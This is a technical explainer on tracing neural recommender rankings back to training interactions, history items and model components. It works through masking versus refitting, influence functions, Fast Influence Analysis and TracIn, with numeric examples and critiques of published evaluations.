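# Tracing a neural recommender's output back to its training data, embeddings and layers

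## How a neural recommender produces a ranking, and what it means to trace it back

A recommender system picks a few items for a particular user from a large catalogue of films, songs, products or news stories. Many such systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what each person will want next from past behaviour alone, using patterns in who watched or bought what. A neural recommender makes that prediction with a neural network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, define it as a network that is trained on recorded user-item pairs, gives every pair a preference score, sorts the items by score and returns the top of the list. The learned numbers inside the network have no evident meaning, so the list comes with no explanation. Tracing the ranking back means working out which parts of the data or the network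 put a given item where it is.

### From interactions to a ranked list

A neural recommender's basic data are interactions, which are recorded events between a user and an item, such as ratings, clicks or views. Clicks and views are easier to collect than ratings but are weaker evidence. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017), He, Nie and colleagues code them as a table with a 1 wherever a user has interacted with an item and a 0 everywhere else. They warn that a 1 does not prove the user liked the item, and that a 0 may only mean the user never came across it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky pointed out the same problem with television data in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), since the set may be on while the viewer is asleep. A user's history is all the items they have interacted with, either as a set or in order of time.

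The model uses these records to learn embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent users and items. It combines them into a score for each user-item pair. The system then sorts the items by score, usually leaves out those already in the user's history, and shows the top ten or twenty.

Only differences between scores matter for the order. The score gap between items X and Y, for one user, is the score of X minus the score of Y, and X ranks higher when the gap is positive. An interaction that raises both scores by 0.2 has a large effect on each score but doesn't change their order. Liu and colleagues therefore write the effect of an interaction on the gap as its effect on X minus its effect on Y. Removing a set of interactions puts Y ahead exactly when the set's effect on the gap is larger than the gap. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) use this condition to search for such sets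 in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) ask why one item ranks above another, and the gap is the natural quantity for answering that question.

### Four kinds of model

Matrix factorization is the simplest model built on embeddings. Each user has a vector p, each item has a vector q, and the score is their dot product, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … . Training adjusts the vectors so that scores are near 1 for recorded interactions and near 0 elsewhere, with a penalty on long vectors. A common procedure holds the item vectors fixed while solving for the user vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. Each user's vector is then the solution to a small regression problem, which has an exact formula. The method is old but still competitive. In *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, Rendle,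 Zhang and colleagues (2021) tuned it carefully, using vectors of up to 8,192 numbers, and it beat a neural autoencoder in six of ten comparisons.

Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) replaces the dot product with a neural network. The main version, by He and colleagues, joins the user's and the item's embeddings end to end and passes the result through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and sets negative values to zero. A final step squeezes the output into a score between 0 and 1. Another version multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and learns a weight for each product. If those weights are all one and the output isn't squeezed, this version is matrix factorization. He and colleagues reported significant gains over older methods, but Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) revisited those experiments in *Neural Collaborative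 Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* and found that a properly tuned dot product substantially outperformed the learned layers. NCF remains a standard test case for explanation methods, perhaps because it is the obvious next step in complexity after a model with exact formulas.

An autoencoder computes a user's vector from their history instead of storing one for each user. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that takes the whole history as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per item in the catalogue. An encoder network compresses the row into a short vector (strictly, a mean and a spread for each coordinate), and a decoder network expands that vector into a probability for every item. The probabilities sum to one, so a click that raises one item's probability must lower the probability of others.

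Sequence transformers also use the order of events. Kang and McAuley (2018) introduced one called SASRec in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. It takes a user's most recent items, up to a fixed number, and adds a position embedding to each item's embedding. The resulting vectors go through blocks of self-attention, which replaces each vector with a weighted mixture of itself and the vectors before it, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The last output vector represents the user at that moment, and its dot product with an item's embedding is that item's score. The history and the candidates share one table of item embeddings, so changing a single embedding can affect scores through either. Researchers still use SASRec routinely. Pandey, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran it on histories of up to 1,000 interactions in *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient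 Sequential Recommendation*. Newer generative recommenders represent each item by a short string of learned codes and predict the codes one after another.

For tracing, the main difference between these models is where the user's vector comes from. In their usual form, matrix factorization and NCF store the vector, and the user's history affects it only through training. Autoencoders and SASRec compute it from the history each time they produce a list. Kang and McAuley tried adding a stored user vector to SASRec, but it brought no improvement, presumably because the model already uses all of the user's actions.

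### What can receive the credit

An attribution is a number that measures how much a component, input or training example contributed to an output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort attribution methods by whether they attribute the output to input features, training data or internal components. They argue that the three literatures, which developed separately, use much the same techniques.

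A recommender's training data include the user's own interactions and everyone else's. *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) looks for influential examples among the user's past ratings and other people's ratings of the recommended item. The input features are the items in the user's history. The internal components can be embeddings or their individual coordinates, layers, or hidden features, which are patterns in the network's intermediate vectors that may correspond to something recognisable, such as a genre.

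A click is often both a row in a recommender's training data and an entry in the history from which the model now computes its scores. "How much did this click matter?" can therefore mean how much it affected training or how much it affects the scores as an input. Image classifiers normally don't have this ambiguity, because the photograph someone submits is not usually one of the photographs used in training.

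### Refitting and masking

Removal with refitting means deleting an interaction from the training data and training the model again. In *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Wang and Li (2022) define the effect of the deletion as the difference between the outputs of two models, one with parameters that minimise the total loss over all interactions and one with parameters that minimise it over the remaining interactions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who has watched *Goodfellas*, *Misery* and *The Godfather* and is recommended *The Godfather Part II*. If the model puts *Apt Pupil* first after *The Godfather* is removed from the training set, they count *The Godfather* as the reason for the original recommendation.

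Masking hides an item in the user's history from a trained model without changing the model's parameters. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) set the item's entry in the history vector to zero and compute the scores again. Varasteh and colleagues also keep the recommender's weights frozen while they search for history items whose removal would reverse two recommendations. Both kinds of result can be explained to a user with the same sentence, "Without this film in your history, you would have seen something else."

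The sentence hides a real difference, which causes much of the confusion in the wider literature. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that disagreements in its own field are usually about which counterfactual is being studied and seldom about the quality of the estimates. It also raises a possibility that refitting and masking both leave out, because they keep the rest of the log unchanged. If the user had never watched *The Godfather*, the service would have shown other films the week after, and the rest of the history would be different too.

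Masking also takes less computation than refitting. It needs one more pass through the network, whereas refitting needs a training run for each interaction being tested. Researchers therefore mostly use influence functions, which estimate the result of refitting from derivatives.

How masking an interaction relates to deleting it and retraining depends on the model. Matrix factorization with stored user vectors has no history input to mask. Rendle and colleagues (2021) note that it must recompute the user's vector whenever new feedback arrives, while an autoencoder runs on the changed input. But they add that the exact formula for the user's vector can be regarded as a way of processing the history. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026) use a variant that derives the user's vector directly from the history, so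 they can mask the history as they would for any other model. In an autoencoder, deleting an interaction everywhere changes the input and, after retraining, the weights. The effect measured by retraining therefore combines the effect of masking with that of the new weights, which may well be small for one interaction among millions.

In a sequence model, an item can be masked by deleting it and closing the gap or by replacing it with a blank. SASRec pads short histories with blank entries on the left, so deleting an item from the middle moves every earlier item one position to the right, while replacing it with a blank leaves the other items in place. The two methods can produce different scores, so a careful study states which one it used.

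### A worked example

A case small enough for pencil and paper shows the two answers parting. Items have two-dimensional vectors, and these stay fixed throughout, so refitting here means solving again for the user's vector only. The user liked A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), and each has the target score 1. Ridge regression with penalty 1 picks the user vector (p₁, p₂) that minimises

(1 − 2p₁)² + (1 − p₁)² + (1 − 2p₂)² + p₁² + p₂².

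This is the user step of matrix factorization without the term that pulls the scores of unseen items towards zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

p₁ = (2 + 1) / (2² + 1² + 1) = 3/6 = 0.5

p₂ = 2 / (2² + 1) = 2/5 = 0.4.

Each numerator is the sum of the liked items' coordinates, and each denominator is the sum of the squares of those coordinates, plus the penalty. The two candidates are X = (1, 0), which scores 0.5, and Y = (0, 1.025), which scores 1.025 × 0.4 = 0.41. X ranks first with a score gap of 0.09.

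Deleting A and refitting leaves the first coordinate at 1 / (1² + 1) = 0.5, so X keeps its score. Deleting B instead lowers the coordinate to 2 / (2² + 1) = 0.4, and X's score falls to 0.4, just below Y's.

For masking, we treat the fitted formula as a frozen encoder whose first coordinate is (2a + b)/6 and whose second is 2c/5. The denominators stay fixed, while a, b and c are each 1 if the corresponding item is in the history and 0 if it is hidden. Masking A gives a first coordinate of 1/6, so X scores 0.167. Masking B gives 2/6, so X scores 0.333.

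| Change | User vector | Score of X | Score of Y | Score gap | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | X |
| Refit without A | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | X |
| Refit without B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.01 | Y |
| Refit without C | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | X |
| Mask A | (0.167, 0.4) | 0.167 | 0.41 | −0.243 | Y |
| Mask B | (0.333, 0.4) | 0.333 | 0.41 | −0.077 | Y |
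| Mask C | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | X |

Under refitting, B keeps X high in the ranking and A has no effect, while under masking, A matters twice as much as B. Both results are exact and correct.

This happens because each liked item appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. Refitting removes the item from both, while masking removes it only from the numerator. When we refit without A, the two changes happen to cancel. The fitted vector already gives A a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, exactly its target, so removing A doesn't change the fit. B scores 0.5 against a target of 1, so including it in the fit raises the first coordinate.

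The effects of masking and refitting also add up differently. Masking A lowers X's score by 0.333 and masking B lowers it by 0.167, which add up to its full 0.5. Refitting without A does not lower the score and refitting without B lowers it by 0.1, but refitting without both reduces it to zero. Either item can largely replace the other, so deleting one at a time does not show how much the pair matters.

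Hu and colleagues computed the frozen version of this sum for real television data. They rewrote each score as a sum with one term per programme watched, and listed the programmes with the largest terms as the explanation. For one viewer, the explanation for *Spider-Man* began with *Batman: The Series* and *Superman: The Series*, and the top five programmes accounted for 40% of the score. The split is exact, but its weights come from a matrix computed from the viewer's whole history (the counterpart of the 6 and the 5 above), and deleting a programme would change that matrix. The 40% therefore describes the fitted score and does not predict what a refitted model would recommend.

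Yao and colleagues return a deleted item to the pool of candidates because the user now counts as not having seen it. This convention can change the outcome. Here, if the model were refitted without A, A would score 1 and move to the top of the list. The example compares only X and Y.

### Who asks

Developers trace recommendations to find faults, and Hu and colleagues called explanations invaluable for tracking down unexpected behaviour. A developer who suspects corrupt records in the training log needs the refitted answer, because the remedy is to delete those records and train again. Auditors may want to know how personal data shaped an automated decision, a demand that Varasteh and colleagues connect with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Users are more likely to want an explanation when they dislike a recommendation, according to research that Yao and colleagues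 cite, and what they can do about it depends on the service. If the service reruns a fixed model on the edited history, masking A lowers X the most. If it refits the model, deleting A has no effect and they would need to delete B instead.

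## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing a training interaction

An influence function starts from a trained model and estimates how much its parameters, and therefore a score, would change if one interaction were removed from the training data. Measuring this effect directly requires retraining the model without that interaction. Doing so for every rating in MovieLens 1M, a public set of 1,000,209 film ratings that researchers often use to test recommenders, would take about a million training runs.

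Influence functions come from statistics, where a few unusual cases can dominate a regression. Cook and Weisberg developed ways to find such cases in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980). Machine-learning papers usually credit the formula below to Cook and Weisberg's book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). The early work dealt with problems of about 24 cases and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang applied the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) and showed how to compute it for models with many more parameters.

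### The derivation

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on one training example z, and R(θ) for the total training loss, including any penalty. Training finds the value θ̂ that minimises R. Now give z an extra weight ε and minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original training problem. At ε = −1 the extra term cancels the copy of L(z, θ) inside R, so z has no effect. Values in between give z a reduced weight.

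At the minimum the gradient, which is the vector of first derivatives, equals zero:

∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The minimising θ depends on ε. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. It enters because ∇R changes only when θ does, and H is the rate of that change. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

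dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Let ŷ be the recommender's score for one user-item pair. By the chain rule, the score moves at the rate

dŷ/dε = −∇ŷᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

To remove z, we follow this rate from ε = 0 to ε = −1 as though it stayed constant:

change in score on removal ≈ ∇ŷᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Everything before the last line is exact, provided that θ̂ minimises R and that R is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Koh and Liang use the average loss instead of the total, so they remove an example with ε = −1/n, where n is the number of examples. Their Hessian is also n times smaller, so the factors of n cancel. They track the loss on a test example, whereas Cheng and colleagues track the predicted rating. The predicted rating suits a recommender better, because nobody knows the true rating when it recommends a film the user hasn't seen.

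The size of the estimate depends on two things that similarity alone doesn't measure. The first is how badly the model fits z, since a perfectly fitted example has a zero gradient. The second is what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the model can move a long way in that direction without fitting the other examples much worse, so one example can have a large effect.

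Koh and Liang used influence functions to trace errors in a model that predicted hospital readmission for 20,000 diabetic patients. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients revealed little about the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, influence functions ranked the four training children highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

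### The worked example again

In the earlier example, the user liked A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), and the fitted user vector was (0.5, 0.4). X's score is simply the first coordinate, p₁, whose part of the loss is

(1 − 2p₁)² + (1 − p₁)² + p₁².

The second derivatives of the three terms are 8, 2 and 2, so the Hessian for this coordinate is 12. The derivative of A's term is −4(1 − 2p₁), which is zero at p₁ = 0.5 because A's residual (its target minus its score) is zero there. A's estimated influence is therefore zero. Refitting without A also left X's score unchanged.

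The derivative of B's term is −2(1 − p₁), or −1 at the fitted value. The estimated effect of removing B is therefore −1/12 ≈ −0.083, while refitting gave −0.1. This small error changes the ranking, because X falls to 0.417 under the estimate and stays ahead of Y at 0.41, but falls to 0.4 after refitting, which puts it behind Y.

The estimate of −1/12 is too small in magnitude because the curvature of 12 includes B's contribution of 2. Removing B leaves a curvature of 10, so the exact answer is −1/10. B's leverage is its share of the curvature, 2/12 = 1/6. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact answer, (−1/12) / (5/6) = −1/10.

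For C, the plain estimate is much worse. C supplies 8 of the 10 units of curvature in the second coordinate, so its leverage is 0.8. The estimated change in Y's score is −0.082, a fifth of the true change of −0.41.

| Item removed | Score affected | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | Refitting | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.333 |
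| B | X | 0.5 | 1/6 | −0.083 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.167 |
| C | Y | 0.2 | 4/5 | −0.082 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

In this model, let M be the sum of aaᵀ over the liked items' vectors a, plus the penalty on the diagonal, and let s = aᵀM⁻¹x measure the link between a liked item a and a candidate x. Masking a changes x's score by −s times a's target, which is 1 for every liked item. The influence function estimates the effect of removing a as −s times a's residual. Refitting without a changes the score by that estimate divided by one minus a's leverage. Item A has a large effect when masked but none when removed because its target is 1 and its residual is 0.

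*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes this correction for general use. It starts from the Newton step, which moves directly to the minimum of a quadratic approximation, using the Hessian computed without the removed data. For squared loss with fixed item vectors, as here, this step gives exactly the refitted answer. For regression-type models, the correction for one example amounts to dividing by one minus its leverage, so it needs no new matrix inversion.

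The plain and corrected influence estimates were tested on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and refitting a logistic regression each time. The plain estimates were typically too small, while the corrected ones were close to the refitted results. The gap between the two estimates was largest when the model had many parameters for the amount of data, and it disappeared under a strong regularization penalty.

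This matters for recommenders because a user's vector may have more coordinates than the user has interactions. The leverages of one user's items sum to at most the number of coordinates. With 16 coordinates and 500 interactions, the average leverage is at most 0.032, and the correction hardly matters. If the user has only ten interactions, the limit of 16 has no effect because each leverage is at most 1 anyway, and most of them can be close to 1 under a weak penalty.

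The correction doesn't fix the estimates for overlapping interactions. Removing A and B together lowers X's score by 0.5, but their corrected influences add up to only −0.1. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a guarantee for such sums only where different examples pull the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, and A and B lie on the same axis. A Newton step for the pair gives exactly −0.5, since the combined gradient is −1 and only the penalty's curvature of 2 remains once both are gone, but this method needs a new Hessian for every set of interactions removed.

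### Avoiding the full Hessian

MovieLens 1M has 6,040 users and 3,706 items. With 64 numbers in each user and item vector, matrix factorization has 623,744 parameters, and its Hessian has about 389 billion entries. Building and inverting the Hessian takes O(np² + p³) operations for n training examples and p parameters.

Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian H by using Hessian-vector products, which give Hv for a vector v without writing H down. If the parameters move a short distance along v, the change in the gradient divided by that distance is approximately Hv. Calculating Hv exactly takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. An iterative solver called conjugate gradients can then use these products to find the vector s that satisfies Hs = ∇ŷ. An exact solution could take p iterations, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

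Once s is known, each training example's influence is the dot product of s with that example's gradient. The same s therefore works for every training example, but only for one score. The solver must be rerun for each new vector, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out about a related solver, so a recommender needs a new run for each user-item pair. The gap between two items' scores needs only one run, with the difference of their gradients on the right-hand side, although *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* computes the two influences separately and subtracts them.

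For large datasets, Koh and Liang also used a random approximation that uses one training example per step. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

### Damping

The formula needs an invertible Hessian, and matrix factorization doesn't provide one. Rotating all the user and item vectors by the same angle leaves every score and vector length unchanged, so the loss is completely flat in that direction. Neural networks add a further problem, since training often stops where the loss still curves downwards in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues.

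The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of H, giving H + λI. In a direction with curvature c, the inverse changes from 1/c to 1/(c + λ). High-curvature directions contribute almost as much as before, while nearly flat ones contribute much less. In the worked example, λ = 12 would halve B's estimate to −0.042.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) explains that λ must exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue, because otherwise the quadratic approximation to the loss has no minimum. Damping also keeps the estimated change small enough for that approximation to be reasonable.

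Damping also changes the counterfactual. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), a damped influence function approximates retraining that starts from the trained parameters and is penalized for moving away from them. The resulting model is different from a recommender trained from scratch without the click, so the estimate doesn't directly tell us what that recommender would show.

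No single value of λ is best in every case. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) finds that as λ grows, the agreement between estimates and retrained models often rises to a single peak and then falls. Finding that peak directly requires the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid, so the paper proposes a substitute measure that can be computed without it. Influence estimates for large models usually rely on approximations of the Hessian that take less compute. In a controlled classification experiment, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that more accurate approximations consistently gave better influence scores.

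Koh and Liang tested damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 training steps, the network still hadn't converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, which the theory requires it to be. With a damping term of λ = 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential training images. This result is encouraging, but modern recommenders are far larger.

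### Fast Influence Analysis

Hessian-vector products reduce the computation to O(np), which is still slow. Cheng and colleagues found that explaining a single prediction on MovieLens 1M could take up to an hour. Their method, Fast Influence Analysis (FIA), uses the fact that each score depends on only a few parameters.

In matrix factorization, the score of user u for item i depends only on their two vectors. If each has K numbers, that makes 2K parameters. FIA treats these as the only parameters that can move and freezes every other vector. An interaction between some other user and some other item contains neither of the two vectors, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. FIA therefore keeps only the n′ interactions that involve u or i, and computes

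change in score on removal ≈ ∇ŷᵀ Hₜ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where Hₜ is the Hessian for those 2K parameters and n′ interactions, and both gradients cover only the same 2K parameters. On MovieLens 1M, n′ is typically a few hundred, against a million ratings in total. With K = 64 the matrix has 128 rows instead of 623,744. The cost falls from O(np) to O(n′K), so it no longer grows directly with the size of the log, although a very popular item will raise n′.

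The recommended pair isn't in the training data, so no single loss term contains both vectors. Under squared loss, the small problem therefore splits into two ridge regressions, one for the user's vector and one for the item's, and Hₜ splits into two matching blocks. The user's past ratings act only through the user's vector, as in the worked example, and other people's ratings of the item only through the item's vector. Neither block can have negative eigenvalues, so the damping of 10⁻⁶ that Cheng and colleagues add should make little difference here. Leverage would also take little computation, but FIA uses the uncorrected estimate.

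Freezing the other vectors leaves out indirect effects. If u's rating of *Dumbo* is removed, *Dumbo*'s vector shifts, then the vectors of other people who rated it, and then those of the other films they rated, possibly including item i. The full Hessian includes these chains of effects, so even an interaction that involves neither u nor i can have some influence. FIA sets that influence to zero. Cheng and colleagues justify this by saying that such interactions have no gradient on the two vectors. That is true, but FIA still leaves out their indirect effects, so it is faster to compute than the full influence function but only approximates it.

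Later methods for deleting data from trained recommenders account for more than the deleted interactions themselves. *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function* (2023) adds an estimate of spillover effects, on the grounds that this suits recommendation better than the influence function alone. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) starts from the deleted interactions, reaches others through shared users and items, and gives more weight to the more influential ones.

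### What changes for NCF

NCF also has an embedding for each user and item, but all user-item pairs share the weights of its layers. Removing an interaction therefore affects a score in two ways, through the embeddings and through the shared weights. Cheng and colleagues estimate the two effects separately and add them. Estimating the embedding effect still takes O(n′K) time. Estimating the weight effect requires a pass over all n interactions, because the shared weights were trained on all of them.

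They then drop the second part, the weight term, because they expect it to be much smaller than the embedding term. When they write the formulas with average losses, the embedding term has a factor of 1/n′ and the weight term has a factor of 1/n, where n′ is in the hundreds and n is near a million. This expectation is reasonable, since one rating out of a million should barely change weights that are also fitted to the others. But the factors alone don't show that the weight term is much smaller, because the two terms also contain different gradients and Hessians. A network can have many shared weights, and small changes to them can add up.

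FIA for NCF can't detect a training interaction that matters mainly because it helped train the shared layers. Calculating the effects on the embeddings and the layers separately and then adding them still leaves out how each affects the other, because new layer weights change which embeddings are best, and vice versa.

### How well FIA matched retraining

Cheng and colleagues tested FIA on MovieLens 1M and on 731,671 Yelp ratings of businesses. For each combination of model and dataset, they picked 100 user-item pairs at random from held-out ratings. For each pair, FIA estimated how much each past rating by that user or of that item influenced the prediction. The researchers then deleted the rating with the largest estimated influence, whether positive or negative, retrained the model several times and averaged the change in the prediction.

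The work exists in two versions, the 2018 paper and the conference paper *Incorporating Interpretability into Latent Factor Models via Fast Influence Analysis* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual changes in each, and the range of computing times for embeddings of 8 to 256 numbers. The slower method uses Hessian-vector products for the whole model.

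| Model and data | Correlation, 2018 | Correlation, 2019 | FIA, seconds | Whole model, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, Yelp | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.95 | 460–2,242 |
| Matrix factorization, MovieLens | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96–1.59 | 167–456 |
| NCF, Yelp | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77–1.38 | 653–2,419 |
| NCF, MovieLens | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89–4.75 | 405–712 |

FIA is clearly faster, by a factor of 135 to 2,411. The matrix factorization results are also good evidence that freezing the other vectors does little harm, at least for the most influential ratings, because retraining could change every parameter. The correlations are lower for NCF, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the dropped weights. The MovieLens figure is somewhat uncertain because it fell from 0.92 to 0.84 between the paper's two versions, although both describe the same test.

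Checking only the largest influence in each case was reasonable because neither model has a single best fit. Two training runs on the same data therefore give slightly different predictions, and this noise can hide a small effect. But the choice limits what can be concluded from the correlations. Each user-item pair contributes one point, so the test compares effects across 100 different predictions. It doesn't check whether the second most influential rating in a history matters more than the tenth, or whether FIA missed a rating with a larger true effect. An explanation that lists several past ratings in order depends on FIA getting both right.

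Koh and Liang had tested the order more directly. For one misclassified image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained a logistic regression 500 times, leaving out a different one each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. As far as I can tell, the only obstacle to a similar test on a recommender is the computation needed to retrain it often enough to average out the noise.

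Looking only at large effects can also raise the correlation. Suppose an estimator always gets the direction right but picks the size at random. If the true effects are evenly split between positive and negative, and the sizes have a standard deviation of half their mean, its correlation with the true effects is 0.8. A correlation of 0.98 is hard to reach that way, but 0.84 may be weak evidence that the sizes are right. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true effect would have a correlation of 1. In the worked example, an error of only a sixth was enough to get the order of X and Y wrong.

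### The Lion King example

Cheng and colleagues illustrate FIA with a MovieLens user who had rated 53 films. A matrix factorization model predicted that the user would rate *The Lion King* 4.04 out of 5. The six most influential of the user's own ratings were as follows.

| Film | User's rating | Estimated change in the prediction if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| *A Close Shave* | 3 | +0.036 |
| *The Best of Aardman Animation* | 3 | +0.034 |
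| *The Princess Bride* | 3 | +0.030 |
| *The Last Days of Disco* | 5 | −0.028 |
| *My Fair Lady* | 3 | +0.027 |
| *Dumbo* | 5 | −0.022 |

These signs follow the 2018 version. The 2019 version subtracts in the opposite order, so it gives *A Close Shave* −0.036, but the meaning is the same. Deleting the user's rating of 3 would raise the prediction to about 4.08.

Cheng and colleagues find the list intuitive because several of the films are animations or comedies, and the ratings of 3 lower the prediction while the ratings of 5 raise it. They suggest telling the user that the prediction is 4.04 "mostly because of" these six ratings. This overstates what FIA measured, since the largest effect is less than 1% of the prediction and four of the six ratings lowered it. The 2019 version partly addresses this by suggesting that developers see the largest effects in either direction and users see only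 the ratings that raised the score. This user would see *The Last Days of Disco* and *Dumbo*.

The order of the list is also unreliable. The estimated effects of neighbouring films differ by 0.001 to 0.005, much less than the effects themselves, and retraining noise that can hide a small effect can easily hide these differences. The two Aardman entries may also partly substitute for each other, as A and B do in the worked example. If so, deleting both could change the prediction by more than 0.07, the sum of their separate estimates.

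## Other ways to credit training data

Influence functions are used because retraining takes a lot of compute. Retraining becomes practical on a small dataset, especially for measuring the effect of whole users or films instead of single ratings. Other methods measure different things, such as what each interaction did to the parameters during training, or how much each interaction contributes when the final score is split into a sum.

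### Deleting and retraining

Arévalo and Salmeron (2025), in *Model-agnostic post-hoc explainability for recommender systems*, delete one user or one item, retrain the model and record the change in its overall accuracy. Doing this for each of the 943 users and 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K takes 2,625 training runs, whereas deleting each rating separately would take 100,000. They tested a small NCF model and singular value decomposition (SVD), a classical method that approximates the rating table by a product of smaller matrices. They also ran NCF on 168,919 Amazon reviews of electronics.

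A user's influence is the model's mean average precision (MAP) with the user minus its MAP without them. MAP is high when relevant items come near the top of people's lists. As a check, Arévalo and Salmeron removed the ten users or films with the highest influence together and retrained NCF, then did the same for the ten with the lowest. The table gives the resulting changes on MovieLens. Precision is the share of recommended items that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant items that the model recommends, and NDCG compares the order of the list with the ideal order.

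| Removed | MAP | MAP, top of list only | Precision | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most helpful users | −2.70% | −0.50% | −4.97% | −4.62% | +3.45% |
| 10 most harmful users | +2.93% | +18.49% | +16.75% | +2.48% | +13.59% |
| 10 most helpful films | −1.88% | +1.55% | −0.24% | −1.86% | −0.38% |
| 10 most harmful films | +3.23% | +1.72% | −0.61% | +2.20% | +0.09% |

The number of ratings did not predict influence well. The most helpful film had only eight ratings, averaging 2.4 out of 5, and the most helpful user had rated 62 films, fewer than average. The gains from dropping ten harmful users look large enough to matter for data cleaning.

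But the evidence is weak. Arévalo and Salmeron report no repeat runs, so some of these changes may be training noise. Their algorithm also deletes users before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the deleted users are missing from the test set too. That alone can't explain the 18% gain, since dropping ten users with a precision of zero would raise an average over 943 users by only 1.1%. A different random split might explain more of it. The NCF model also performed poorly. Its average error was 2.98 stars, while always guessing 3 would never be off by more than 2. This is probably because NCF's output lies between 0 and 1, while the ratings run from 1 to 5.

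Influence also depended on the model. User 2, the most helpful user for NCF, was not among the top five for SVD. The method runs on any model, and Arévalo and Salmeron see the SVD results as confirming that it works for any model, but they didn't repeat the ten-user check for SVD.

Overall accuracy doesn't explain why a person sees one film ranked above another. The same retrained models could show this, because the change in the gap between two films' scores is the gap in the new model minus the gap in the old one. After a deletion run, each further question requires computing only a few scores.

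### Following the training run

TracIn credits an example with the progress that training made while using it. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the method, which later papers usually cite under the first author's surname, Pruthi. Stochastic gradient descent trains a model in small steps. A step on example z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ). To first order, this lowers the loss on another example z′ by η ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ). Adding up these products over every step that used z would mean replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

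TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z′, θₖ).

Here θₖ is the k-th checkpoint and ηₖ is the learning rate at that time. Replacing ∇L(z′) with −∇ŷ credits a score ŷ instead of a loss. The formula contains no Hessian and doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum. It does require storing one copy of the model per checkpoint. For matrix factorization on MovieLens 1M with 64 numbers per vector, ten checkpoints contain 6.2 million numbers.

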